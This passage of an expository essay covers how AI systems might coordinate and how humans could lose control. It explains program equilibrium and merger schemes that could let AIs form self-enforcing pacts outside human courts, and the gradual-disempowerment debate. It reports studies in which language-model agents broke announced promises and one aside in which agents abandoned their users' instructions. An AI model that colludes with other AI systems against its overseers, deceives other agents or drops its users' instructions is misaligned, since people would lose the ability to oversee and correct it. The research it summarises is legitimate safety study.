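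| **First waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **First is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting. The same is true of the second when the first is off, so each system accepts human control when it runs alone. If both are running, both waiting is an equilibrium in which each gets 6. Both acting is also an equilibrium, because a system that waited while the other acted would get 2 instead of 3.

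The systems will not necessarily ignore their operators. With these payoffs, each system does better by waiting unless it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act, so the danger arises only when each strongly suspects that the other will act.

Agrawal and colleagues also find a condition under which control over each agent does carry over to the group. When two agents act together, the result must be worth the sum of what their actions would be worth separately. They call this condition "knife-edge" because control can break down when the actions help or interfere with each other. Actions in a negotiation usually affect each other, so approving agents one at a time would not be enough. Anderson makes the same point about safety tests in general, most of which examine single agents.

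### How a well-informed representative can do harm

Even a loyal agent that knows more than its principal can make the principal worse off. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues prove this in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) with a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender can guess which of two equally likely states the world is in, or decline to guess. At the same time, the attacker chooses left or right. In each pair of payoffs, the defender's is listed first.

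| | Attacker goes left | Attacker goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender guesses correctly** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Defender declines** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Defender guesses wrongly** | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without an AI, guessing is too risky, so the defender declines. The attacker expects this and goes right, which gives the defender 3. If the defender has an AI that knows the state and can reveal it privately, the AI does so, because a correct guess is always better for the defender than declining. The attacker knows about the AI and therefore goes left, which gives the defender only 2.

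The AI gives good advice, but its presence changes what the attacker expects. The defender would do better if the AI could commit to saying nothing, but the attacker would not believe a mere promise of silence, because the AI would always have an incentive to help once it knew the state. Mattsson and colleagues show that public advice can do even more harm. In their example, the AI reduces the defender's average payoff from 2 to −3.5. Because these examples are constructed, they prove that the problem can occur but don't show how common it is.

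Krier's agents face a related difficulty because they are supposed to communicate in detail what the people they represent want. If lorries have a right to use the street, an agent that reveals a child's asthma also reveals that the family would pay a great deal to keep the lorries away. Krier suggests cryptographic methods that would let agents combine people's preferences without exposing private data. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to withhold some information to get better prices, though an agent that reveals too little may miss a deal that would have suited both sides.

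### Who enforces the deals

Krier's proposal still needs a state to enforce agreements, protect people from violence and prohibit actions, such as releasing a pathogen, that no payment could make acceptable. He also discusses the economist Daron Acemoglu's objection that people who hold political power cannot make a binding promise not to abuse it later, because nobody stands above them to enforce the promise. A government could therefore break even an excellent settlement that agents had negotiated with it.

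Krier answers that public records of deals and automated audits would make abuses easier to detect and riskier to commit. That could restrain a government that feared voters or courts, but it would do less to restrain AIs that had become stronger than the state. Even a perfectly loyal representative could bargain with those AIs using only what the person it represents could offer or withhold.

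## The view that competition pushes humans out without any agreement against them

Humans could lose their influence even if no AI plotted against them or disobeyed its owner. Owners might remove people from one decision after another because firms and countries that kept people involved would fall behind, and an informer would have no plot to expose.

### Companies that stop needing people

The best-known account of how this could happen is AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). His story begins with software that advises managers. Companies find that it can manage their staff directly, and those that automate less begin to lose business. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing negotiate faster with each other than with firms run by people, so they increasingly trade with each other. Eventually they can supply everything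 they need among themselves. Critch calls this network the production web.

People don't object much at first. They leave their jobs with generous payments, and goods become so cheap that it is hard to convince a court that the companies are harming anyone. But each company has come to pursue something like maximum production in its own industry. By the time people agree that this threatens their survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies then use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

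Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers automate their work before managers do. Something like this first step has already happened at Anthropic, where Claude was writing over 90 per cent of the code by September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries either copy them or lose importance.

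The outcome is the same no matter who takes which step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. In the production web, competition keeps companies moving toward the same outcome, because a company that keeps people in slow roles shrinks while its rivals grow. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI might therefore change very little.

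A later reader of the post objected that Critch assumes the most efficient method always wins. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a company that automates too much. Both could slow the process and might give governments time to act.

### Whether the story needs another failure

Other researchers objected that poor coordination could not produce this ending by itself. In the comments under the post, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, asked why an AI that served its company's shareholders would keep building factories while the shareholders ran out of food and air. It could warn the board and work as hard to secure food as its rivals worked to secure electricity. If it did neither, it would be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and better alignment would solve the problem.

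Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his account, the board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its decisions. Rival companies stop holding such meetings and move faster, so the board tells its AI to carry on without meetings too. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift away from what the board wants. Every board would prefer that all of them slowed down, but they fail to agree. Even if each of a million decisions preserved 99.99 per cent of what people valued, almost nothing would be left if nobody corrected the losses.

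Christiano replied that an AI which keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. The dispute is partly about what "misalignment" means, but a more important disagreement is about how much a company or country would lose by continuing to look after people.

Christiano thinks a group that looked after people would lose very little. He estimated that a group saving 95 per cent of its income, while everyone else saved and reinvested 99 per cent, would lose only about half its share of the world's wealth as the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is only about 31 per cent. But if looking after people took half of the group's income, it would keep only about 1 per cent of its original share. Critch agrees that supporting humans would be cheap in the long run, but he thinks the advantage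 of ignoring their interests would be larger early on, when companies and countries were racing to automate.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argued that a few governments could stop the race. He reasoned that honest AI advisers would warn leaders that the leaders would die along with everyone else, and that the great powers have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Critch still put the chance that such a race would cause human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, compared with about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single AI. Shulman accepted that competition is the main reason anyone would give a poorly aligned AI enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. He and Critch disagreed mostly about whether to work on alignment or on coordination.

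### Removing the human decision-maker as a game

Critch's boards face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two firms each earn 10 while a person approves their major deals. A firm that removes this person gains 4 from working faster, but the resulting mistakes and lost trust do 6 in damage, split equally between the two firms. In each pair of payoffs, the first firm's is listed first.

| | Second firm keeps its human | Second firm removes its human |
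|---|---|---|
| **First firm keeps its human** | 10, 10 | 7, 11 |
| **First firm removes its human** | 11, 7 | 8, 8 |

Each firm gains 1 by removing its human, whatever the other does. Both therefore do so and earn 8, although they would earn 10 if both kept their humans.

The incentive to remove humans grows with the number of firms because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage it causes. With 100 firms, a firm that removes its human gains 4 and loses 0.06 from the damage it causes, for a net gain of 3.94. If all 100 do it, each still ends up with 8. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds the same structure in a model of layoffs, where the damage is the spending that firms lose when workers lose their wages. It also proves that non-binding agreements cannot help, since automating is the best choice even for a firm that expects its rivals to keep the agreement.

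The next table shows what would change the result for two firms.

| Change | What a firm gains by removing its human | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms make a promise that nobody enforces | 1 | Both remove |
| Both face a fine of 2 for removing | −1 | Both keep, and each earns 10 |
| Only the first firm faces the fine | −1 for the first, 1 for the second | The first keeps and earns 7, the second removes and earns 11 |
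| Every deal must wait a day, which cuts the gain from speed to 2 | −1 | Both keep, and each earns 10 |

Any fine above 1 is enough if inspectors catch every violation. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to be more than 10, which is about as much as a firm earns. A fine in only one country leaves that country's firm with 7, compared with 8 without the rule. A mandatory delay instead removes much of the reason to cheat.

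Firms might also restrain themselves if they could watch each other and expected to keep competing. Suppose each of two firms threatens to remove its human for good once the other does. Both then do better by keeping their humans if the chance of another round is at least one in three. With 100 firms, the chance must be at least about two in three, and all the other firms must respond if even one removes its human.

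The problem would be easier if working fast paid off only when other firms were fast too. If a firm that removed its human alone earned 9 instead of 11, it would be an equilibrium for both firms to keep their humans, and another for both to remove them. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models automation this way. Firms can stay with human workers if they expect others to, but once everyone has automated, no firm gains by going back alone. The production web seems to combine both games, since automation gives each company an advantage and makes it a better partner for other automated companies.

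### Trading faster than people can react

Financial markets provide evidence about what happens when competition rewards speed. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They found 18,520 cases in which a price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and by more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds. For comparison, they note that a chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds to recognise that her king is in check.

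Johnson and colleagues found that events lasting less than about a second followed a different pattern from longer ones, and inferred that only machines were trading at that speed. The prices do not show who made each trade, but no person could have reacted to one of the shortest events before it ended.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was slower and much larger. According to the American regulators' report, an investment fund used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, passed many of the contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This extra volume made the program sell faster.

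Many firms had set their systems to stop during a sharp fall so that people could assess the risk. As these firms stopped separately, fewer buyers were left and prices fell further. The futures exchange then automatically paused all trading in the contract for five seconds. This pause applied to every firm and helped the contract's price begin to recover.

Markets are therefore evidence that competition removes people from fast decisions, but weaker evidence that people then lose control of the system. People still owned the trading firms, exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and regulators introduced new automatic trading pauses for individual shares. However, an exchange can halt all its traders at once, whereas no comparable body could halt trade among automated companies spread across many countries.

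### A social network where humans could only watch

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. It resembled the discussion site Reddit and had the line "Humans welcome to observe" on its home page. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) recorded more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments. The agents did most of their work elsewhere, as personal assistants or coding tools.

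*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. Humans had no part in setting these norms through discussion on the site. A study cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that the top 10 per cent of posts received 96.64 per cent of upvotes. It is unclear how much of the agents' activity was truly social, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether it was largely an "as-if performance".

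Humans were also more present than the home page suggested. The security company Wiz found an exposed database containing millions of access keys, and called Moltbook a network that "any human can control" in a report cited by *Form Without Function* (2026). Moltbook shows that agents can quickly fill a place meant only for them and develop norms there. But it is weak evidence for Critch's story, in which humans disappear because they are too slow, since Moltbook's founder excluded them by design. Its agents also controlled nothing that people needed.

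### How the economy, the state and culture could stop serving people

A government could impose a fine or a delay to keep people involved in decisions, but it would need a reason. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because they need them, and that AI could remove this need. It makes the same argument about the economy and culture.

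| | Why it serves people now | How AI could weaken this | How the loss could spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People earn money by working and spend it on what they want | AI does the work, so less money goes to workers | Companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion |
| State | It needs people's taxes, labour and cooperation | AI companies pay the taxes, and AI does the work of officials, soldiers and police | Leaders have less reason to share wealth or protect rights |
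| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so those that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI can create and spread ideas without human followers | People become more willing to give up their remaining power |

Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If wages disappeared, people would lose much of their influence over what companies produce. The little work that AIs might permanently leave to people would not restore that influence.

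Their example for the state is countries that live on oil revenue. These governments need little tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so they have less reason to listen to everyone else. A government funded by AI companies could be similar. It might also have AI police that never refused an order, which would remove one of the last protections against a bad ruler.

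Attempts to repair one system can make people more dependent on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives every citizen an income. People can still buy what they want, but they now rely on the government's payments, and it no longer relies on their earnings. They could try to protect themselves through elections, but that depends on voters not being persuaded by AI-made propaganda. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the three systems could fail together even though each now helps to restrain the others.

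They distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, which they compare to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, people are comfortable but have little say in what happens. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce and share more work, but their peoples remain marginal within modern states. In the severe outcome, AIs outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

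Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI income and developing AI delegates to speak for people. But they warn that the more valuable the opportunities firms must give up to follow a rule, the more they will try to evade it. A country that adopts such rules alone may also fall behind, like the firm in the table that pays a fine its rival does not.

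### Criticisms and replies

Tom Davidson is less worried about gradual disempowerment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI or leave power with a small group of humans. He guesses that humans all losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

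His economic argument is that if AIs do all the work but own nothing, all income goes to their owners. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax those wages heavily, and competition among easily copied AIs could push them down to the cost of running the AIs. Most people might become poor, but humanity as a whole would not.

Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that protects it, and that income can go to somebody in name only. Britain's tax office collects revenue for "His Majesty", but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. A reader pointed out that English kings did not give up their power peacefully, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown. The example still shows that formal ownership can outlast real control, but it is weaker evidence that control can be lost without a fight.

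Another reply was that losing property is more dangerous when no one can earn a wage. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a person who lives entirely on investments and loses them may have no other income. The state's protection would therefore matter more than it does today, even if people start out rich.

Davidson also asks how the process would disempower the people at the top. He thinks the leaders of a few countries and AI companies could ask honest AIs what was coming and agree to stop it. Kulveit doubts that these leaders are as free as they look, because a president or chief executive often serves the institution more than it serves them. An AI aligned with the institution could continue that pattern. Davidson responds that leaders who saw this happening could change the AI's goals. That would protect the leaders, but the public might still have no influence.

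Davidson adds that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI were well aligned, since humans are often selfish or incompetent. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported in November that AI company leaders disagreed about whether people should ever willingly give up control. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes.

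A separate criticism is that these stories leave out people's resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. People who expect to lose their jobs or their say in politics may organise long before they lose either. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they mostly explain why this would be hard. Resistance does not guarantee a good result, and Jedlička himself expects it could lead to major social conflict.

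AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* points out that no known competition of this kind has ended in anything as bad as extinction. That record is only partly reassuring, because every earlier economy and army needed people. AI Impacts adds that AI could also make such competition less destructive, for example by giving rivals better information about who is ahead in an arms race.

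Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the argument he was criticising. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and AIs that do not seek power but spend more than 99 per cent of what they produce on their own aims. People use them anyway because they would fall behind without them. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. In his scenario, countries cannot easily agree to stop because each wants to inspect the other's AI before trusting it to keep a promise. Inspection would require access to the AI's training data and code, which neither country will give to a rival's AI that nobody has inspected.

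## Whether AIs can make binding agreements that humans cannot join

Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to avoid the inspection problem that stops Davidson's rival countries from making a deal, because they could reason about each other's code. Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied programs that read each other's code, and have proved that such programs can cooperate in games where each player would normally betray the other. Most of the proofs rely on conditions that today's neural networks do not meet.

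### Programs that cooperate with their copies

In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player in a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma submit a computer program, which receives the other player's code and then chooses a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program compares the opponent's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit this program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets 3 instead of the usual 1. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. The commitment holds without a court or future meetings between the players because neither can change a program after submitting it.

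This equilibrium is fragile. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives an example in which someone changes a comment in one program's code, a note that doesn't affect what the program does. Both programs then defect because the two files no longer match. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

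Players who can talk beforehand can agree on the exact code. But this is much harder when people write complicated programs separately and at different times, as the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld said in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). Copies of one company's model could use the rule more easily than AIs from rival companies, which would need it most.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system is sound, no opponent can trick it into cooperating and then defect.

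Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that two FairBots can cooperate even though each first needs proof that the other will. By the theorem, if a proof system can prove that a statement P is true if P has a proof, then the system can prove P itself.

Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P had a proof, each program would find it, and because the proof shows that the other program cooperates, each would cooperate. P would then be true. This reasoning uses only the two programs' rules, so the proof system can itself prove that if P has a proof, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate.

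Let A mean that the first program cooperates, B that the second does, and □X that X has a proof. The programs' rules give □A → B and □B → A. Together these imply □(A and B) → (A and B), so by Löb's theorem both programs cooperate.

The proof of the theorem avoids an endless loop by using a sentence that refers to itself, which here is "If this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate." If it had a proof, the programs could use that proof to establish that both will cooperate, and they would then do so. The sentence is therefore true, and this argument is a proof of it.

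FairBots can cooperate even if people write them in different programming languages or give them somewhat different proof systems. But a FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots but defects against programs that always cooperate.

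Real programs cannot search for proofs forever, but Critch showed that they still cooperate when each considers only proofs up to a large enough maximum length. Checking every possible text in alphabetical order would still take far too long, but the programs could try a known proof of cooperation first.

Small changes to the rule can reverse the result. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied a program that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, although the program never exploits a cooperator and seems more lenient than FairBot because it cooperates by default. The reasoning is the same as before, except that they end up proving "both programs defect".

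When Critch and colleagues described two FairBot-like programs to about 100 computer science students and staff, around 95 per cent wrongly guessed that the programs would run out of time and defect. Critch and colleagues also list ten open problems, several about what two short, fully visible programs would do. Even AIs that could read each other's code perfectly might therefore end up in conflict if their designers had chosen the wrong default.

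### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also run its opponent's code and copy its move. If both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) solves this with a program that cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise runs its opponent's code and copies its move.

Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability 0.05, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. A's program will probably simulate B's, which will probably simulate A's, and so on. Each step has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain, so the chain averages 1/0.05 = 20 steps. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one after it, so they all cooperate.

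This resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. A program that always defected against Oesterheld's would score 5 in 5 per cent of games and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2, while a program that cooperated would score 3. Lowering the probability to 0.01 would reduce the defector's average to 1.04 but lengthen the average chain to 100 steps.

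The table compares the programs, assuming they have enough time to find the proofs they need.

| Rule | Same rule in different code | Opponent that always cooperates | Opponent that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate only with an exact copy | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Cooperate unless there is proof of defection | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
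| Oesterheld's program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates 5 per cent of the time |

The methods can also work together, so AI developers would not all have to choose the same one for their systems to cooperate. Suppose one program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent would match its cooperation, and the opponent uses Oesterheld's rule. The opponent either cooperates outright or copies the first program, so the proof is easy and both cooperate. Oesterheld worked this out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

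Simulation gets harder with more players. In a three-player game, each program has to simulate two others, so if the probability of skipping this step is 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average. Ten levels down, there would be about 600 simulations, and the number would keep growing. With Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences, each simulation would start about 18 more.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) avoid this problem in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, so that every simulation stops at the same entry. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot support every agreement that comparing code can. Suppose one of three players cheats only occasionally. The other two may catch it in different simulations, so one punishes it while the other keeps cooperating. A large coalition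 of AIs would therefore need a common source of random numbers as well as access to each other's code.

### What the theorems leave open

These theorems prove that cooperation is possible, but not that AIs would choose it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem, which shows that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria, including any that gives every player more than the others could limit that player to as punishment.

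In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1. Suppose A's program cooperates 60 per cent of the time and B's always cooperates. A gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 on average, and B gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If B submits any other program, A's program always defects and B gets at most 1, so B accepts the unequal deal. Programs that read each other could enforce a pact that gave humans a generous share just as effectively as one that gave them nothing. They could also make threats believable, which gives each side a reason to commit first.

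Both players can benefit even when only one of them can predict the other. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, give an example in which Alice considers letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI is honest, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has told the AI to steal, it takes all her savings. Alice expects theft, so she keeps her money in the bank.

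Bobble then shares enough code for Alice to pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate Bobble and see what it will do. In the new equilibrium, Alice pays for the simulation five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking. Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time. Compared with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

If the simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would run it just as often, but Bobble would cheat only 1 per cent of the time. When it is cheaper for people to check an AI, its owner has to be more honest to keep their business.

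Simulation can also harm both sides. Kovařík and colleagues describe two people who could found a company and earn 100 each. One of them would keep her earnings in an account protected by a four-letter password. If her partner could simulate her, he could learn the password and take the money. She expects this and refuses to start the company, so both get nothing. AIs that let others read everything about them would face the same danger, so they would want to reveal only what is needed to prove they will keep a promise.

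### Merging into one AI

Dai and Ruthenis suggest that two AIs, A and B, could merge by building a joint successor and handing it their resources. They would not have to watch each other afterwards. If A's utility is U and B's is V, the successor would maximise wU + (1 − w)V, where w is the weight on A's goals.

A small change in the weights can greatly change what the successor does. Suppose A's goal is to make staples, B's is to make paperclips, and each AI's utility is proportional to its share of the universe. With equal weights, every division is equally good by the successor's goals. With a weight of 0.51 on A's goals, the successor makes only staples. If each AI's utility is instead the square root of its share, equal weights give an even split, and a weight of 0.6 on A's goals gives A about 69 per cent. AIs whose utility is proportional to their share might have to write the division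 into the successor's goals directly, or choose the weights by lottery.

Before merging, the two AIs would need to check several things.

| What each AI must verify | How its partner could cheat |
|---|---|
| The successor pursues the agreed sum | By hiding code that favours its own goals |
| The partner described its goals truthfully | By exaggerating how much it cares about each outcome |
| The successor will keep these goals as it learns | By designing it to drift |
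| The partner handed over everything | By keeping money, computers or a secret copy of itself |

Exaggeration matters because it effectively changes the weights. With square-root utility and equal weights, A could raise its share from 50 to 69 per cent by claiming to value everything 1.5 times as much as it really did.

Dai thought it would be much easier to check a successor during its construction than to prove what code an existing AI was running. This is plausible for checking the successor's goals, since both AIs could watch every step. But each AI would still need to know a great deal about its partner to be sure that the partner had kept nothing back. A merger might still work despite some cheating if the successor were so powerful that a hidden copy of the partner could not threaten it.

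Dai suggested that AIs that could not merge could each change their own goals to a common set while a trusted third party checked the changes. He noted that this might stop working once only two groups were left, because no third party would remain.

### The problem with neural networks

Today's leading AIs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. Nobody can look up a utility function in them, and they may not have one. Lin, Zhu and colleagues write in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) that other agents cannot understand a network's strategy when it is stored as these numbers. Feeding one network's numbers into another would take an enormous amount of computation, and it is unclear what the second network should do with them.

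A FairBot needs to prove what its opponent will do, and nobody knows how to prove much about the behaviour of a large network. This is a strong objection to applying FairBot or Dai's merger to current systems. Oesterheld told Filan that he regards the theorems about proof as partly a metaphor for agents with good beliefs about each other.

Critch and colleagues think their results could extend to agents that form beliefs in other ways, as long as the agents can represent how they reach those beliefs and what resources this takes. They also prove a version that allows for chance but still requires each program to prove something about the other. If each program cooperates with probability 0.95 once it can prove that the other will cooperate at least that often, both cooperate at least 90 per cent of the time.

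Simulation is more promising, because an AI could run a copy of another without understanding how it works. It would need the other AI's complete network and a way to give the copy the same information as the original. Companies keep their best models' weights secret from rivals, so one company's AI usually cannot run another's. Each company's engineers can run their own model, so for now they are better placed to predict it than the AIs it might conspire with.

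More capable AIs might get around these limits by learning to interpret each other's networks, or by building a successor with goals written in readable code. Either would support Yudkowsky's argument, but neither follows from the theorems, which assume that each player can read the other.

### What current models do with promises and code

Current models often break promises that nobody enforces. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games. Five agents played each game for ten rounds. In every round, each agent made a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose what to do. Agents could announce any action without penalty and were not bound by it.

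How often the agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. In groups of identical models, Claude never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depended on the least effort any agent made, but did so 61.9 per cent of the time in a game where one agent had to make a sacrifice to save the rest. Llama's rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the agents had usually already described the deviation in their private plans.

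Agents sometimes broke their word in ways that helped the group. In one game, the agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each gained by ordering an expensive meal, although all of them did better if everyone ordered a cheap one. Groups of Llama agents usually announced that they would order expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones. They earned 2.99 each, almost the 3 available from full cooperation. GPT agents broke their word about as often, but they all ordered expensive meals and earned 2 each.

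Llama also behaved as if other models' announcements were binding, while GPT and Claude behaved as if they carried no commitment. The table shows average payoffs in the restaurant game when one agent announced first and the other four agents ran on a different model.

| Group | Single agent | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with four GPT agents | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama with four Claude agents | 0.02 | 2.62 |
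| Claude with four GPT agents | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten rounds. Llama did even worse when it announced last, apparently because it had more announcements to believe. At first, Claude and GPT promised cheap meals but ordered expensive ones about 90 per cent of the time. By the fourth round they announced their expensive orders honestly. Their trust in each other rose, but they never cooperated.

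These results are evidence that AIs don't automatically trust one another, or even agree on what a promise means. They are weaker evidence about binding agreements, since the agents had no way to make one. The agents also had instructions to maximise their own outcome, and newer models may behave differently. But agents sometimes keep a bargain that nobody enforces, as the Claude agents did when they gave up their users' instructions after losing a contest.

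Language models could have more success if they wrote their promises as programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tested language models in games where each could see the other's code. Lin and colleagues describe it as the first work to use language models in this way. In Lin and colleagues' method, a language model reads an opponent's strategy as source code and writes a program in response. It then revises the program based on its score and on tests of whether the code runs.

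The method solved several simple coordination games and one in which agents gather food on a grid. Players in coordination games gain by matching their plans, so these results are weak evidence of whether the models could prevent betrayal when a player would gain from it.

Programs that read each other's code can also be misled. Filan took part in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for human-written programs, many of which cooperated if the opponent's code contained a promise to cooperate. Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament in which the winner seemed to contain the words other programs looked for but defected anyway. A misleading comment might fool a language model in the same way.

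When a program makes the move, however, nobody needs to understand the network that wrote it. An AI could write a promise as a hundred lines of ordinary code and give that code control of a payment. Both another AI and a human programmer could check the code.

### Whether humans are shut out

Code inspection is only one way to make a promise binding. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that institutions can support cooperation by linking one game to others, changing the payoffs or making conditional promises binding. The table compares some of these methods with code inspection.

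| Method | Why the promise holds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A court makes a cheater pay | The cheater may be stronger than the court |
| Deposit with a third party | A cheater loses the deposit | Cheating may be worth more than the deposit |
| Published rules and inspections | Others can see a breach and respond | The rules may change or have secret exceptions |
| Code inspection | The program can act only as written | The code may be fake or too complex to check |

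Deposits can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma without any knowledge of code. A player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. If each player leaves more than 2 with a third party who will keep the deposit of anyone who defects, each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. An AI could make such a deposit in money or computing power, but no deposit would deter it if defecting gave it control of everything, including the deposit.

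Rules and inspections can work even between rivals. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, cites the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries let others fly over their territory to monitor military activity. Critch and colleagues suggest that human organisations could cooperate as FairBots do. Two organisations would each adopt a policy of cooperating once they knew that the other would. After inspecting each other's policies, culture and staff, they would sign a statement that both would cooperate. The statement would give each the assurance its policy required, though it would not be a contract.

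Institutions also protect outsiders in a way that code does not. Clifton notes that the law does not usually let someone make a threat credible by asking to be locked up for failing to carry it out. Courts also generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements. AIs that wanted to conspire against humans could not rely on human courts, so they would especially need agreements that enforce themselves.

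Humans can use such agreements even if AIs cannot read human minds. Suppose an AI submits a program that cooperates if a human has already cooperated and otherwise defects. The human checks the program and then moves first. The human gets a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so the human cooperates and the AI also gets 3. This works if the program can see the human's move, the human cannot take it back, and the AI cannot alter the program.

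Several tools would make an AI's promise easier to verify:

- Secure hardware could confirm that the program people inspected is the one that is running. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a player might supply fake code or change it after sharing it.
- Proof checkers could let people accept a proof from an AI they do not trust. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a simple program can check each step.
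- Tests on copies could show how an AI behaves when it has a chance to break its word. They would work only if the AI could not tell a test from the real situation.
- Independent auditors could examine an AI's weights and training without revealing them to a rival.

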